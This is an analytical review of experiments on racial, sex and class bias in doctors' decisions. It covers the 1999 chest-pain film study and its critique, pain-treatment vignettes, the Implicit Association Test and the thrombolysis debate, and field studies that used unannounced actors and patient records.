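Another weakness is that all 90 doctors who saw a 70-year-old Black woman in the films saw the same actor. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of her race, sex and age from those of her face, voice and way of describing pain. Psychologists call this a failure of stimulus sampling, because the experiment used many doctors but only one actor to represent older Black women.

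In a note quoted by Justman and published alongside the critique, the journal's editors wrote that the findings rested mostly on how doctors reacted to the older Black actress, and less on how they reacted to the younger one.

More doctors would not have helped. Suppose that an actor's manner typically moves the referral rate up or down by 5 points, whatever the actor's race. Each race-and-sex group had only two actors, so the gap between two groups would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points through casting alone, even with a million doctors. The gap between Black and white women was about 12 points, with a standard error of 3.7 points from the sampling of doctors. Adding the two sources together gives

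√(3.7² + 5²) = 6.2 points,

and chance would then produce a gap of 12 points about 6 times in 100 instead of fewer than 1 in 100. The 5 points are invented for the example. Nobody can estimate the real figure from this experiment, because it had no second actor of the same race, sex and age to compare.

An experiment with photographs suggests that differences between individuals can be large. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, plotted results for 197 pairs of photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person, attached to profiles that others could accept or reject. Profiles with a white person's photograph had an acceptance rate 3 percentage points higher on average, but the difference in individual pairs ranged from 25 points in favour of the white photograph to 17 points in favour of the Black one. Some of that spread is noise because the estimate for any one pair is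 rough, but a researcher who had used only one pair could have reported severe discrimination in either direction.

The physicians rated the actors on scales from −3 to 3. They rated the Black women friendlier and happier than any other group, with a happiness score of 0.67 against −0.20 for the white women. Perhaps a patient who seems cheerful also seems less ill. Justman infers that bad acting skewed the results, but the ratings don't support this. The physicians scored the Black women as highly for communication as the white women and the Black men, and higher than the white men.

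They also judged the Black actors to be of lower social class, although every patient had the same job and equivalent insurance:

| Patient | Average rating of social class (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|
| White man | 0.69 |
| Black man | −0.09 |
| White woman | 0.76 |
| Black woman | 0.14 |

Perceived class cannot fully explain the referral gap, because the Black men scored lowest on this scale and doctors referred them as often as the white men. The ratings do show that doctors can imagine different lives for patients with the same stated occupation. It is unclear whether this difference is a flaw in the experiment. It is a flaw if these particular actors simply looked or sounded poorer. But if the doctors assumed lower status because the patients were Black, that assumption is one of the ways race affects a decision, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect under study.

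Schulman and colleagues had anticipated the worry about personality. When they added all the physicians' ratings of the patients to their analysis, the main results did not change. They also argued that their tests of race and sex would remain valid even if the ratings captured the patients' traits imperfectly, because the design was balanced and randomised.

The adjustment is useful evidence against the simplest explanations, such as doctors finding one actress hostile or hard to follow. The argument from randomisation is weaker, because random assignment made the doctors who saw one actor similar to those who saw another. It did not make the actors similar, and rating scales cannot capture every difference between two people. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe the ideal laboratory experiment on discrimination as one that measures reactions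 to the exact same person while changing only that person's race. A film cannot do this, and although a written case comes closer, the reader has to imagine the patient.

### The reply and the surviving result

Schulman and colleagues answered the critique in the same July issue. According to the July 1999 item in California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, they conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion but maintained that the result was important, and they hoped it would encourage doctors to look for ways to eliminate unconscious bias. The editors accepted responsibility for the media's overinterpretation and wrote that "the evidence of racism and sexism in this study was overstated". The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that a lower rate for Black women mattered regardless of how it was reported.

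The researchers were guessing when they suggested unconscious bias as the cause. They said in the original article that they could not assess what form any bias took, but that subconscious perceptions seemed more likely to them than overt prejudice.

A real difference remains after the critique. Doctors given the same clinical facts referred the two Black actresses about 12 percentage points less often than the six other actors. Chance in the assignment of doctors is an unlikely explanation, since the comparison with white men gave P = 0.004. By chance, 41% of the doctors who saw the Black actresses were women, against 27% to 30% in the other groups, but adjusting for the doctor's sex changed nothing important. Both actresses contributed to the gap, though unequally, which makes it harder to attribute to one odd performance. Race and sex together are a plausible cause, and the experiment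 is modest evidence that some primary care doctors in the 1990s treated Black women with chest pain differently. It is not good evidence about Black men or white women. The doctors were also volunteers at professional meetings, who may have been better informed than their colleagues or more interested in heart disease.

PR News' *Media Needs Better Clarification of Controversial Medical Research* reported that the July articles correcting the February one got far less coverage than it did. The journal drew up guidelines for dealing with the press, which called for giving absolute rates, converting odds ratios to risk ratios, checking that the comparison is the right one, and questioning whether the outcome is desirable.

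By then, according to Penn LDI's *1999 NEJM Article on Physician Racial, Gender Bias Stirs Controversy*, the experiment had put health disparities on the public agenda. Soon afterward, Congress funded *Unequal Treatment*, the Institute of Medicine's influential report on race and health care, which discussed the experiment at length and called for others to replicate it. Researchers have since run more chest pain experiments, including one in which physicians had help from an AI model.

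## Later vignette experiments on race, sex and class

Since 1999, researchers have used vignettes to study many other decisions, such as whether to prescribe opioids, diagnose depression or recommend contraception. A patient's sex changed doctors' responses fairly consistently when the complaint suggested heart disease. Race made no difference on average in most experiments, though in some its effect depended on another trait of the patient or the doctor. Fewer experiments tested class, and the effects they found were small or limited to some patients.

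### Race and pain treatment

Black Americans get less treatment for pain than white Americans. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of emergency patients with broken limbs. In that study, 57% of Black patients and 74% of white patients got painkillers, although both groups reported similar pain.

Researchers have had trouble reproducing this gap in vignette experiments. In the largest one, *The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions* (Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues, 2003), a patient's race or ethnicity did not affect whether emergency physicians would prescribe opioids. The sample was 2,872 physicians, with a response rate of 53%. But each physician read three cases, each about a patient of a different ethnicity, and FitzGerald and Hurst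 think this probably revealed the study's purpose.

Burgess, Crowley-Matoka and colleagues (2008), in *Patient race and physicians' decisions to prescribe opioids*, asked 382 primary care physicians whether they would switch a man with chronic low back pain to a higher dose or a stronger opioid. Each physician received only one version of the case, which hid the comparison. The 12 versions varied the man's race (Black or white), whether he behaved in a "challenging" way, for example by demanding a particular narcotic, and whether he seemed confident, dejected or angry.

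Race alone had no significant effect. When the patient was not challenging, 55.1% of doctors would have stepped up treatment for the Black man and 64.3% for the white man. With about 95 doctors in each group, the standard error of that 9-point gap is 7 points, so chance could easily produce it. Challenging behaviour lowered the figure for the white man to 54.5% but significantly raised it for the Black man. FitzGerald and Hurst report that the researchers had expected challenging Black patients to get less medication, and suggest that a racial stereotype may explain the result. Because the result was unexpected, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

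In the best-known experiment on race and pain, Hoffman and colleagues looked for a cause of the gap. They recruited 418 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) and analysed responses from the 222 who were white, American-born and native speakers of English. Each trainee read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a treatment as accurate if it included a narcotic, because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one. The trainees then rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven were false, including the statement that Black people have thicker skin.

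The trainees as a whole showed no significant racial gap in pain ratings or treatment. The gap depended on how strongly they held the false beliefs. The table gives the estimates for trainees one standard deviation above and below the average:

| False beliefs | Pain rating for the Black patient | Accurate treatment for the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than average | 0.45 lower than for the white patient | 15 points less often |
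| Weaker than average | 0.48 higher than for the white patient | 6 points more often (within chance) |

The two gaps in pain ratings nearly cancel out, so the experiment is evidence about which trainees underrate a Black patient's pain but does not show that trainees in general do.

The beliefs were also weaker than the article's summary suggests. Hoffman and colleagues write that half of the trainees endorsed them, but that half includes anyone who rated even one false statement "possibly true". The average rating was 1.97 on a six-point scale on which 2 means "probably untrue". Trainees with stronger false beliefs rated the white patient's pain higher than other trainees did, while ratings of the Black patient's pain hardly varied with belief.

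The treatment result also depends on the statistical model. The main analysis gave P = 0.018, but logistic regression gave P = 0.061. Researchers cannot assign beliefs at random, so something else about these trainees could explain their answers.

*False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 non-white trainees from the same study. These trainees held the false beliefs about as often as the white trainees, but their beliefs did not predict a racial gap in pain ratings or treatment. The researchers suggest that non-white trainees either ignore the beliefs or correct for them. A simpler possibility is that the link among white trainees was partly due to chance. The link differed significantly between the two groups (P = 0.015 for pain and 0.027 for treatment), but that comparison reuses the white trainees'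 answers, so any chance pattern in them would affect it too.

FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2016 study by Hoffman and colleagues, and it failed. The failure weakens the general theory, but the replication did not test medical trainees. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated only experiments from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and tested one result from each article. Hoffman and colleagues had used that website for a separate experiment, in which 92 white lay people rated how much various injuries would hurt a Black or a white person. The link with false beliefs in that experiment was only just significant (P =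 0.040).

### Different impressions, similar decisions

In several experiments, clinicians formed different impressions of patients from different groups but made much the same decisions about them. FitzGerald and Hurst describe two American experiments from 2005 in which 321 psychiatrists and 178 primary care physicians watched films of older patients with possible depression. The patient's race and sex did not significantly affect the diagnosis, but the doctors rated white patients as higher in social class. In a 2011 experiment, 33 hospital doctors treated an actor who played a critically ill patient. They thought Black patients were more likely to want intensive treatment to prolong life, but made the same decisions for Black and white patients.

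Sheringham and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment on depression in the UK and the United States that also found little bias in decisions overall. But British doctors were less certain of the diagnosis when the patient was Black, and doctors paid more attention to Black patients' physical symptoms than to their psychological ones.

The New Zealand experiment with Mr Wiremu and Mr Williams is the most detailed example. For *Ethnic bias and clinical decision-making among New Zealand medical students* (2018), Harris, Cormack and colleagues invited all 888 final-year medical students in the country, and 302 took part. Most answered questions about a man with chest pain and a man with possible depression, each randomly described as Māori or New Zealand European. According to *Ethnic bias amongst medical students in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, the students rated Māori patients in general as less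 compliant, less motivated and less confident than European patients.

The students' answers to the chest pain case showed little sign of these beliefs. Their willingness to recommend a clot-dissolving drug averaged 3.26 out of 5 for Mr Williams and 3.25 for Mr Wiremu. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.23 to 0.24, so an average gap of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely.

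In the depression case, the students ranked five ways to begin treatment. On average, they ranked antidepressants 0.28 of a place lower for the Māori patient and social support and counselling 0.29 of a place higher. These two results are linked, because moving one option down a ranking moves another up. Harris and colleagues ran 35 tests. Four gave P values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two, and two of the four met the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to allow for the number of tests. The antidepressant result did not meet that threshold, but it matches the lower rate at which New Zealand doctors prescribe antidepressants to Māori, so it is worth testing in a separate experiment.

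The students may also have been wary of appearing biased, because they were told on the opening page that the study was about bias among medical students, although the page did not mention ethnicity.

### Sex and heart disease

Between 2004 and 2009, McKinlay and colleagues published several articles on an experiment with filmed patients who had symptoms of heart disease. They varied the patient's age, sex, race and class and showed the films to 384 primary care doctors, 128 each in the United States, the UK and Germany. The doctors watched during a normal working day, a more realistic setting than the exhibition halls of the 1999 experiment. About 60% to 65% of the doctors invited took part.

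The patient's sex had the broadest effects, according to FitzGerald and Hurst. British and American doctors asked men more questions than women and prescribed the least heart medication to middle-aged women. American doctors were less likely to carry out four of five types of physical examination on women. They were also less certain that a middle-aged woman had heart disease than that a man of the same age did, and were twice as likely to give the woman a mental health diagnosis.

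Some of this difference could be warranted, because heart disease is less common in middle-aged women than in men of the same age. Researchers tested this by also asking 256 American doctors how common the disease is in each sex. For 48% of the doctors, the answers were inconsistent with their judgement of the patient in the film, and the doctors' beliefs about prevalence did not explain their lower certainty about women. Lower prevalence is also a weak reason to examine women less, because a physical examination costs little and is most useful when the doctor is unsure.

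In another experiment with 256 American doctors, researchers prompted some of them to consider heart disease. Those doctors ordered more tests for it, but the patient's sex and age still made a difference. In the Dutch autism experiment, by contrast, a prompt had removed the effect of ethnicity.

An Israeli experiment that gave 172 physicians written cases had similar results. The physicians rated women's risk of heart disease lower than men's and were less inclined to prescribe women aspirin and cholesterol-lowering drugs.

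Race had narrower effects in the films. American doctors were less certain of heart disease when the patient was Black. They were also more likely to ask Black patients about smoking, though British doctors were not. But race did not affect how closely the American doctors followed clinical guidelines.

### Class

McKinlay and colleagues found that the patient's class had no effect on decisions in the UK or the United States. Two other experiments did find effects. When Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues told emergency physicians that a patient had a prestigious job and a regular doctor, opioid prescribing rose by 4% for migraine (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 8%) and by 6% for back pain (3% to 8%). Part of this increase may be warranted, since a regular doctor can monitor the patient's opioid use.

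In the 2010 contraception experiment, providers recommended intrauterine contraception less often to white women of low socioeconomic status than to white women of high status. They also thought that low-status women of any race knew less and were more likely to have a sexually transmitted infection or an unintended pregnancy.

In experiments published in 2014 and 2015, Haider and colleagues tested the effects of both race and class on the decisions of trauma surgeons and other acute care clinicians. They found a few isolated differences, including in whether clinicians diagnosed appendicitis or pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection that often spreads through sex, and in whether they ordered an MRI scan of the neck. The first would have been serious, because mistaking appendicitis for an infection delays an urgent operation, but neither of these differences survived further analysis.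 The same group had earlier tested 211 new US medical students and, as Harris and colleagues note, found no consistent differences by the patient's race.

Class may also explain part of what looks like an effect of race. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assume that Black people feel less pain than white people. In two further experiments, the researchers traced this assumption to beliefs about status and the hardship that goes with low status.

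### Six cues at once

*Unconscious bias in students of health professions* (Meidert, Höglinger and colleagues, 2025) varied six cues in written cases: sex, age, occupation, sexual orientation, a Swiss or foreign surname, and whether the illness was physical or mental. The researchers invited 2,176 students of nursing, physiotherapy, midwifery and related subjects at a university in Zurich. Of these, 470 took part, and the researchers analysed the answers of 422.

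No cue had a consistent effect. Students expected a slightly better relationship with female patients than with male patients in one case, and a slightly worse one in another. Meidert and colleagues attribute the few significant results to chance, because they ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

This test was fairly easy to pass. The students answered questions such as whether they would postpone a break to help the patient, but did not diagnose or treat anyone. Most answers were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference between patients. The surname may also have mattered. The foreign patient was called Kumarsami, and in the earlier Swiss experiment doctors had treated Serbian patients worse but not Ghanaian ones.

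### Counting the studies

Summaries can make this research look more uniform than it is. For example, Meidert and colleagues cite the New Zealand experiment as showing a preference for European patients in the vignettes, but Harris and colleagues had found very little such preference there.

FitzGerald and Hurst found evidence of bias in 35 of the 42 articles they reviewed, including 20 of the 25 that used vignettes. The other 17 measured automatic associations, mostly with the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task. Tallying positive and negative studies like this is called vote counting. It gives a study of 33 doctors the same weight as one of 2,872, and a gap of 2 points the same weight as a gap of 20.

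The result also depends on what counts as one study. FitzGerald and Hurst point out that eight of the articles appear to use the same data from McKinlay and colleagues' films. All eight are among the 20 positive vignette articles, so counting them as one experiment leaves 13 positive experiments out of 18. Seven of those 13 tested only other traits, such as age, AIDS or mental illness. Excluding them leaves 11 experiments on race, sex or class, of which the review counts six as positive. The table shows what the review reports about each of these 11. A dash means the experiment did not test the cue or the review gives no result for it.

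| Experiment | Clinicians | Race | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease films, three countries | 384 | Some effects | Effect | No effect |
| Heart disease films, beliefs about prevalence | 256 | – | Effect | – |
| Heart disease films, prompted doctors | 256 | – | Effect | – |
| Preventing heart disease, Israel | 172 | – | Effect | – |
| Choosing a heart procedure | 544 | No effect | No effect | – |
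| Depression, psychiatrists | 321 | No effect | No effect | – |
| Depression, primary care | 178 | No effect | No effect | – |
| Contraception | 524 | Only at low status | – | Only among white women |
| Opioids, emergency physicians | 2,872 | No effect | – | Small effect |
| Opioids, back pain | 382 | Only with behaviour | – | – |
| Simulated critical illness | 33 | No effect | – | – |

Even the count of six positive experiments is debatable. The experiment on heart procedures counts as positive because doctors responded to circumstances such as a patient's demanding career, although race and sex made no difference. The large opioid experiment counts as negative, although occupation had a small effect.

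The patient's sex made a difference in all four experiments on diagnosing or preventing heart disease, but in none of the other three that tested it. Some effects were large, such as the doubled rate of mental health diagnoses. Only the three-country films showed effects of race that did not depend on the patient's status or behaviour, and even there race did not affect some decisions. There is too little evidence on class to establish a pattern, and the clearest estimate is the 4% to 6% rise in opioid prescribing.

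Positive results are also easy to get by chance when researchers measure many outcomes. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of k tests falls below P = 0.05 is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for ten tests and 83% for 35. A reviewer who counts any significant difference as evidence of bias will therefore find it in many studies where there is none.

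Selective publication makes this worse, because journals may be less interested in experiments that find no effect. FitzGerald and Hurst acknowledge that it could have affected their review. It also inflates published effects. With 100 doctors for each version, only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more reach significance. If the real gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by a factor of nearly three or more. Holzmeister and colleagues found similar inflation when they repeated 26 online social science experiments. The effects in the repeats averaged 45% of their original size.

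Other flaws could hide a real bias. FitzGerald and Hurst list seven articles whose authors told participants the purpose of the study, including two on the heart disease films. Twelve articles gave no response rate, and in seven others it was below 40%, with a low of 2% in a study of 81 doctors. Doctors who respond may be more careful than those who don't. Sheringham and colleagues rated only 10 of the 21 vignette studies in their own review as good quality.

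Most of these experiments were also too small to detect a modest gap. If doctors choose a treatment for about 55% of patients, researchers need roughly 1,550 doctors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Of the 11 experiments in the table, only the one with 2,872 emergency physicians came close to that size.

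## Whether vignettes and implicit bias tests predict real care

Vignette experiments don't show why doctors answer differently about Black and white patients, or whether the same doctors treat real patients differently. Some researchers have looked for the cause with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which they take to measure automatic associations with a social group. If such associations affect decisions, doctors with higher scores should show larger racial gaps in their vignette answers. But that result wouldn't show that doctors treat real patients the way they answer vignettes, and vignettes could predict real care even if IAT scores predicted nothing.

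### How the Implicit Association Test works

In the race version of the test, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words such as "joy", and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words such as "evil". In another round, the faces swap keys. The assumption is that people sort faster when they already associate the faces with the words that share their key. The score is

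D = (T₂ − T₁) / S,

where T₁ is the person's average time when white faces share a key with pleasant words, T₂ is the average time when Black faces do, and S is the standard deviation of the person's times. Someone with averages of 750 and 900 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 400 scores 0.375. Zero means no difference in speed, and a positive score means a preference for white people. Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias*, treat scores within 0.15 of zero as neutral, scores from 0.35 to 0.65 as a moderate preference and anything higher as a strong one.

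Critics dispute what these labels mean. In John Tierney's 2008 *New York Times* column *In Bias Test, Shades of Gray*, the psychologist Hart Blanton objected that a small group of people had looked at the spread of scores and picked the labels that seemed right. He added that people score lower after seeing pictures of African-Americans enjoying a picnic, which is odd for a test of a lasting trait. Justman repeats another common objection, that the test may measure how familiar people are with a stereotype rather than whether they believe it.

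The scores are also unstable. Kalbaugh, Beidelman and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care*, give a correlation of 0.50 between people's scores on different occasions. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average will, on average, score only half a standard deviation above it the next time. That is too unreliable for judging an individual doctor. It also weakens any link between scores and decisions. If the true correlation with some behaviour were 0.30, researchers would on average measure

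0.30 × √0.50 = 0.21,

and a small study could easily miss it.

### The thrombolysis experiment

Green, Carney and colleagues (2007), in *Implicit Bias among Physicians and its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*, were the first to compare physicians' IAT scores with their treatment decisions. They invited all 776 residents in internal and emergency medicine at four academic medical centres in Boston and Atlanta. The residents read about Mr Thompson, a 50-year-old with chest pain and a heart tracing that suggested a heart attack. His photograph showed either a Black or a white man. Doctors could not open his artery with a balloon, so the residents had to decide whether to give thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots but can cause dangerous bleeding.

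The researchers made the photographs by blending several faces, then chose two Black and two white composites that looked similar in age and attractiveness. This reduces the problem of relying on one actor for each kind of patient. After deciding on treatment, the residents answered questions about their racial attitudes and took three IATs. One was the standard race test. The other two measured whether residents associated Black people with being uncooperative, one in general and one with medical procedures.

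Of the 287 residents who finished, 67 had some idea of the study's purpose from colleagues who had already taken part. Green and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, which left 220, or 28% of those invited.

The residents reported no preference for either race, but their average score on the race IAT was 0.36. They chose thrombolysis for 52% of Black patients and 48% of white patients, a gap well within chance. However, residents with higher IAT scores were less likely than those with lower scores to treat the Black patient and more likely to treat the white one (P = 0.009 for the interaction between IAT score and patient race). Scores on the IAT about cooperation with medical procedures, which seems the most relevant to this decision, did not interact significantly with patient race (P = 0.21).

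### Dawson and Arkes's objections

Neal Dawson and Hal Arkes criticised the experiment in the journal that had published it. They objected, among other things, to phrases suggesting that treatment changed as a doctor's bias increased. Each resident took the test only once, so the experiment compared different residents and couldn't show what happened when one resident's bias increased. In *Response to Dawson and Arkes*, Green, Carney and Banaji (2009) replied that they had made no causal claims.

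Dawson and Arkes were right about this. The researchers randomised only the patient's race, although the original article said that random assignment "provides confidence in the causal interpretations that are drawn". Residents with high scores may have differed from the others in training, experience or politics, and any of these could explain their different choices.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the interaction. As Tierney described the critique, residents with low scores strongly preferred to treat the Black patient, while those with high scores less strongly preferred to treat the white one. The supposedly more biased doctors were therefore closer to treating both patients equally.

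Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. The residents who saw a Black patient and those who saw a white one had similar IAT scores. At the average score of 0.36, the racial gap should therefore be close to the overall gap of 4 points in the Black patient's favour. Suppose the gap shifts by 40 points towards the white patient for each full point on the IAT (an invented figure). Then

gap = 4 − 40 × (score − 0.36).

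| IAT score | Usual label | Gap in favour of the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | 18 points |
| 0.36 | Moderate preference for white people | 4 points |
| 0.46 | Moderate preference for white people | 0 points |
| 0.80 | Strong preference for white people | −14 points |

In this example, only the doctors with a moderate preference for white people on the IAT treat both patients equally, and the doctors whose IAT scores indicate no bias have the largest gap in the table.

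Green, Carney and Banaji replied that it is a mistake to read treatment rates off such a graph. They argued that an interaction is what remains after subtracting the overall effects of race and IAT score, and that this remainder always looks like two crossing lines, whatever the original rates were. They also rejected any conclusion about doctors at particular points on the IAT scale.

Their argument holds if the question is only whether the racial gap varies with the score, and P = 0.009 is evidence that it does. To find out whether high scorers undertreat Black patients, one has to look at the actual treatment rates. The crossing lines show only what remains after subtracting the averages, and they can't answer this question because that subtraction always makes them cross.

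Each side is partly right about what particular scores mean. The study had 220 residents, with few at either end of the scale, so any estimate for the lowest or highest scorers is rough, and Dawson and Arkes's description of those groups could partly reflect chance. But Green and colleagues had defined zero as no racial bias and recommended that doctors take the test to become aware of their biases. That advice makes most sense if doctors who score near zero treat patients equally, and the experiment did not show that they do.

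The original article contains a better defence. The residents thought heart disease was a more likely cause of the pain when the patient was Black (4.08 against 3.71 on a five-point scale). If they were right, Black patients should have received more treatment, so equal treatment rates could conceal undertreatment. But the direct test of this was inconclusive (P = 0.06). The two patients also had identical symptoms, so it is unclear why the residents' estimates should differ.

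Dawson and Arkes also wanted the residents to list other possible diagnoses. Mr Thompson's pain was stabbing and his breastbone was tender, which is not typical of a heart attack. Green, Carney and Banaji replied that an emergency doctor has to decide on treatment in any case. That is true, but a list might have shown whether the residents suspected different diseases in Black and white patients.

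### Other studies of IAT scores and decisions

Most later research has not found the same link. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias* (Dehon, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) covers nine studies, with 1,910 participants in total, that compared physicians' IAT scores with their clinical decisions. Most used vignettes. Two of the nine, including the thrombolysis experiment, reported a relationship, and the reviewers rated the evidence from both as low quality. Haider and colleagues' experiments with surgeons found no link.

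A 2018 review by Maina and colleagues covered a wider range of health workers and outcomes. Of the 14 studies in it that used vignettes or simulated patients, six found an association and eight did not. Justman quotes a passage from the review that lists four positive studies, and he thinks even four is too many. One, a dissertation, found that IAT scores predicted treatment regardless of the patient's race. Another concerned how well counsellors expected to get on with their clients. He concludes that only one trial has ever linked unconscious bias to clinical decisions.

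These tallies have the same weaknesses as other vote counts, and many of the studies were too small for a null result to mean much. Gonzalez and colleagues, for example, tested 75 young physicians in New York. Among the 25 who saw a Black actor with heart trouble and had usable scores, the correlation between worse clinical reasoning and scores on an IAT about medical cooperation was 0.36. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.66, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200 doctors in that group alone.

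The evidence is stronger for how doctors talk to patients. FitzGerald and Hurst describe a study in which Black patients rated clinicians with higher IAT scores lower on patient-centred care. In another study, of 40 primary care clinicians, those with higher scores communicated less well during visits. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that conversation is more automatic than diagnosis, so doctors have less chance to correct themselves.

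Even here, the IAT may not be the best predictor. *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* (2026) reports a field study in which Black patients rated how well they had worked with their genetic counsellors. The counsellors' IAT scores were almost unrelated to these ratings (correlations of −0.06 to 0.03). Their self-reported medical stereotypes predicted the ratings better (−0.32 to −0.39). Asking people what they believe, as Hoffman and colleagues did in their pain experiment, may therefore be more useful than giving them an IAT.

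### Comparing vignettes with practice

In the early 2000s, the physician John Peabody and colleagues tested whether vignettes measure the quality of care that doctors actually give. They sent actors with rehearsed symptoms to clinics without telling the doctors which patients were actors. After each visit, the actor filled in a checklist of what the doctor had asked, examined and ordered. The researchers also scored the notes from these visits and had the same doctors work through written cases of the same conditions.

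The written cases were more demanding than most vignettes in bias research. Doctors wrote their own responses instead of picking from a list of treatments. They wrote down what they would ask the patient, then received the answers and moved on to the examination, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Average scores on the written cases were a little lower than those from the actors' checklists and higher than those from the medical notes, which left out some of what the doctors had done.

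This is good evidence that open-ended vignettes can measure average quality, but little evidence that they can measure bias. Suppose doctors follow 70% of a guideline's steps in written cases, whether the patient is Black or white. In the clinic, they see equal numbers of Black and white patients, and follow 75% of the steps for white patients and 65% for Black patients. The average is 70% in both settings, but the 10-point racial gap appears only in the clinic. To validate a vignette as a test of bias, researchers would have to compare the gap between groups in the vignette with the gap in real care.

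### Unannounced actors

Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, came closer to measuring bias in practice. They recruited 96 primary care physicians and cancer specialists, who agreed to hidden recordings and two unannounced visits from actors. The physicians did not know the study was about race. The results cover 183 visits to 90 of them.

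The study's 17 actors played a man who had recently moved from another state and had lung cancer that had spread to his bones. He was taking more than his prescribed dose of opioids and was still in pain. The researchers sent the clinic invented scans and notes before each visit. Each physician saw either two Black actors or two white ones, chosen at random, and took an IAT only after both visits. Even when prompted, the physicians identified them as actors in only 15% of visits.

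White actors left without an opioid prescription in 22% of visits and Black actors in 30%. The standard error of that 8-point gap is at least 6.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

The gap again varied with IAT scores. For each extra point on the test, the odds of a prescription were 47% lower for a Black actor and 376% higher for a white one. Neither change was significant, but the difference between them was:

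odds ratio for the interaction = 0.53 / 4.76 = 0.11 (P = 0.029).

A full point is almost two standard deviations of the physicians' scores, so an effect stated per point looks larger than it would be between two typical physicians.

Physicians with low scores prescribed opioids more often to Black actors than to white ones, the same pattern Dawson and Arkes had seen in the thrombolysis data. Fiscella and colleagues had not expected this result. They suggest that some physicians overcompensate to avoid seeming biased, but they know of no evidence that low scorers do so more than others.

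The design is much more realistic than a vignette, and random assignment makes the Black and white groups comparable, but two findings in different settings are not enough to establish the pattern. Only two of the seven outcomes in the field experiment showed an interaction between race and IAT score, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. They also used a new, unvalidated version of the IAT that included some faces in pain. Because the physicians did not answer a written version of the case, nobody knows whether a vignette would have predicted their prescriptions.

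### Records and procedures

Two studies from 2025 used records of real patients. For *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from an American health system for language that cast doubt on what patients had said, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (someone who gives an unclear account of their illness). Trained reviewers first labelled 2,337 excerpts to teach software to tell doubt from other uses of the same words. A patient who "insists" on seeing a cardiologist, for instance, is demanding but not necessarily unreliable.

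Only 0.82% of notes contained such language. After adjustment for age, insurance, mental illness and other factors, the odds of finding it were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients, a difference of roughly two notes per thousand. Because the language is rare, this odds ratio is close to a risk ratio, unlike the one in the 1999 catheterization experiment. Beach and colleagues think these words are only the most visible sign of a wider problem, since clinicians can also express doubt with quotation marks or phrases such as "she says".

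The records cannot show which patients actually gave confusing accounts, so the gap is not a direct measure of bias. But the study identifies a step that most vignettes leave out, in which the doctor decides whether to believe the patient. If doctors disbelieve Black patients more often, an experiment that presents the symptoms as facts will miss it.

Kalbaugh and colleagues linked vascular specialists' IAT scores to records of their operations. They invited 2,512 American specialists to take the test and could match 218 to a national registry. Their analysis covered 6,588 patients with claudication, leg pain when walking caused by narrowed arteries. Most such patients do well without surgery. Guidelines do not support operating on arteries below the knee for this condition, because it can increase the risk of losing the leg. Even so, 19% of the Black patients in the registry and 13% of the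 white patients had undergone such a procedure.

Among specialists whose IAT showed a preference for white people, being Black raised a patient's odds of a below-knee procedure more than it did among other specialists. The ratio between the two effects was 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 2.57. Before adjustment for the patients' health and other factors, it was 1.42 and not significant (P = 0.12). The result is fragile because it depends on the adjustments, and the patients were not randomly assigned to their doctors. Most of the operations also took place before the specialists took the test, some of them years before.

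The amputation results are weaker than they look. Black patients of specialists with a preference for white people had 2.34 times the odds of losing a leg within a year, compared with white patients of the same specialists. For specialists with no preference, the odds ratio was 1.29 and not statistically significant. The second estimate is so imprecise (confidence interval 0.33 to 4.99) that the two odds ratios could easily differ by chance.

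If the link to procedures is real, it shows that bias can mean overtreatment as well as undertreatment. In separate research, Kalbaugh and colleagues found no link between IAT scores and whether patients received recommended drugs. The registry monitors this closely, so perhaps bias matters more where doctors have more discretion.

### Why vignettes might understate bias

One explanation for the null results in vignette studies is that doctors have time to consider the evidence and remember to treat everyone alike. In a clinic, the same doctors may be tired, behind schedule and interrupted, and so rely more on mental shortcuts.

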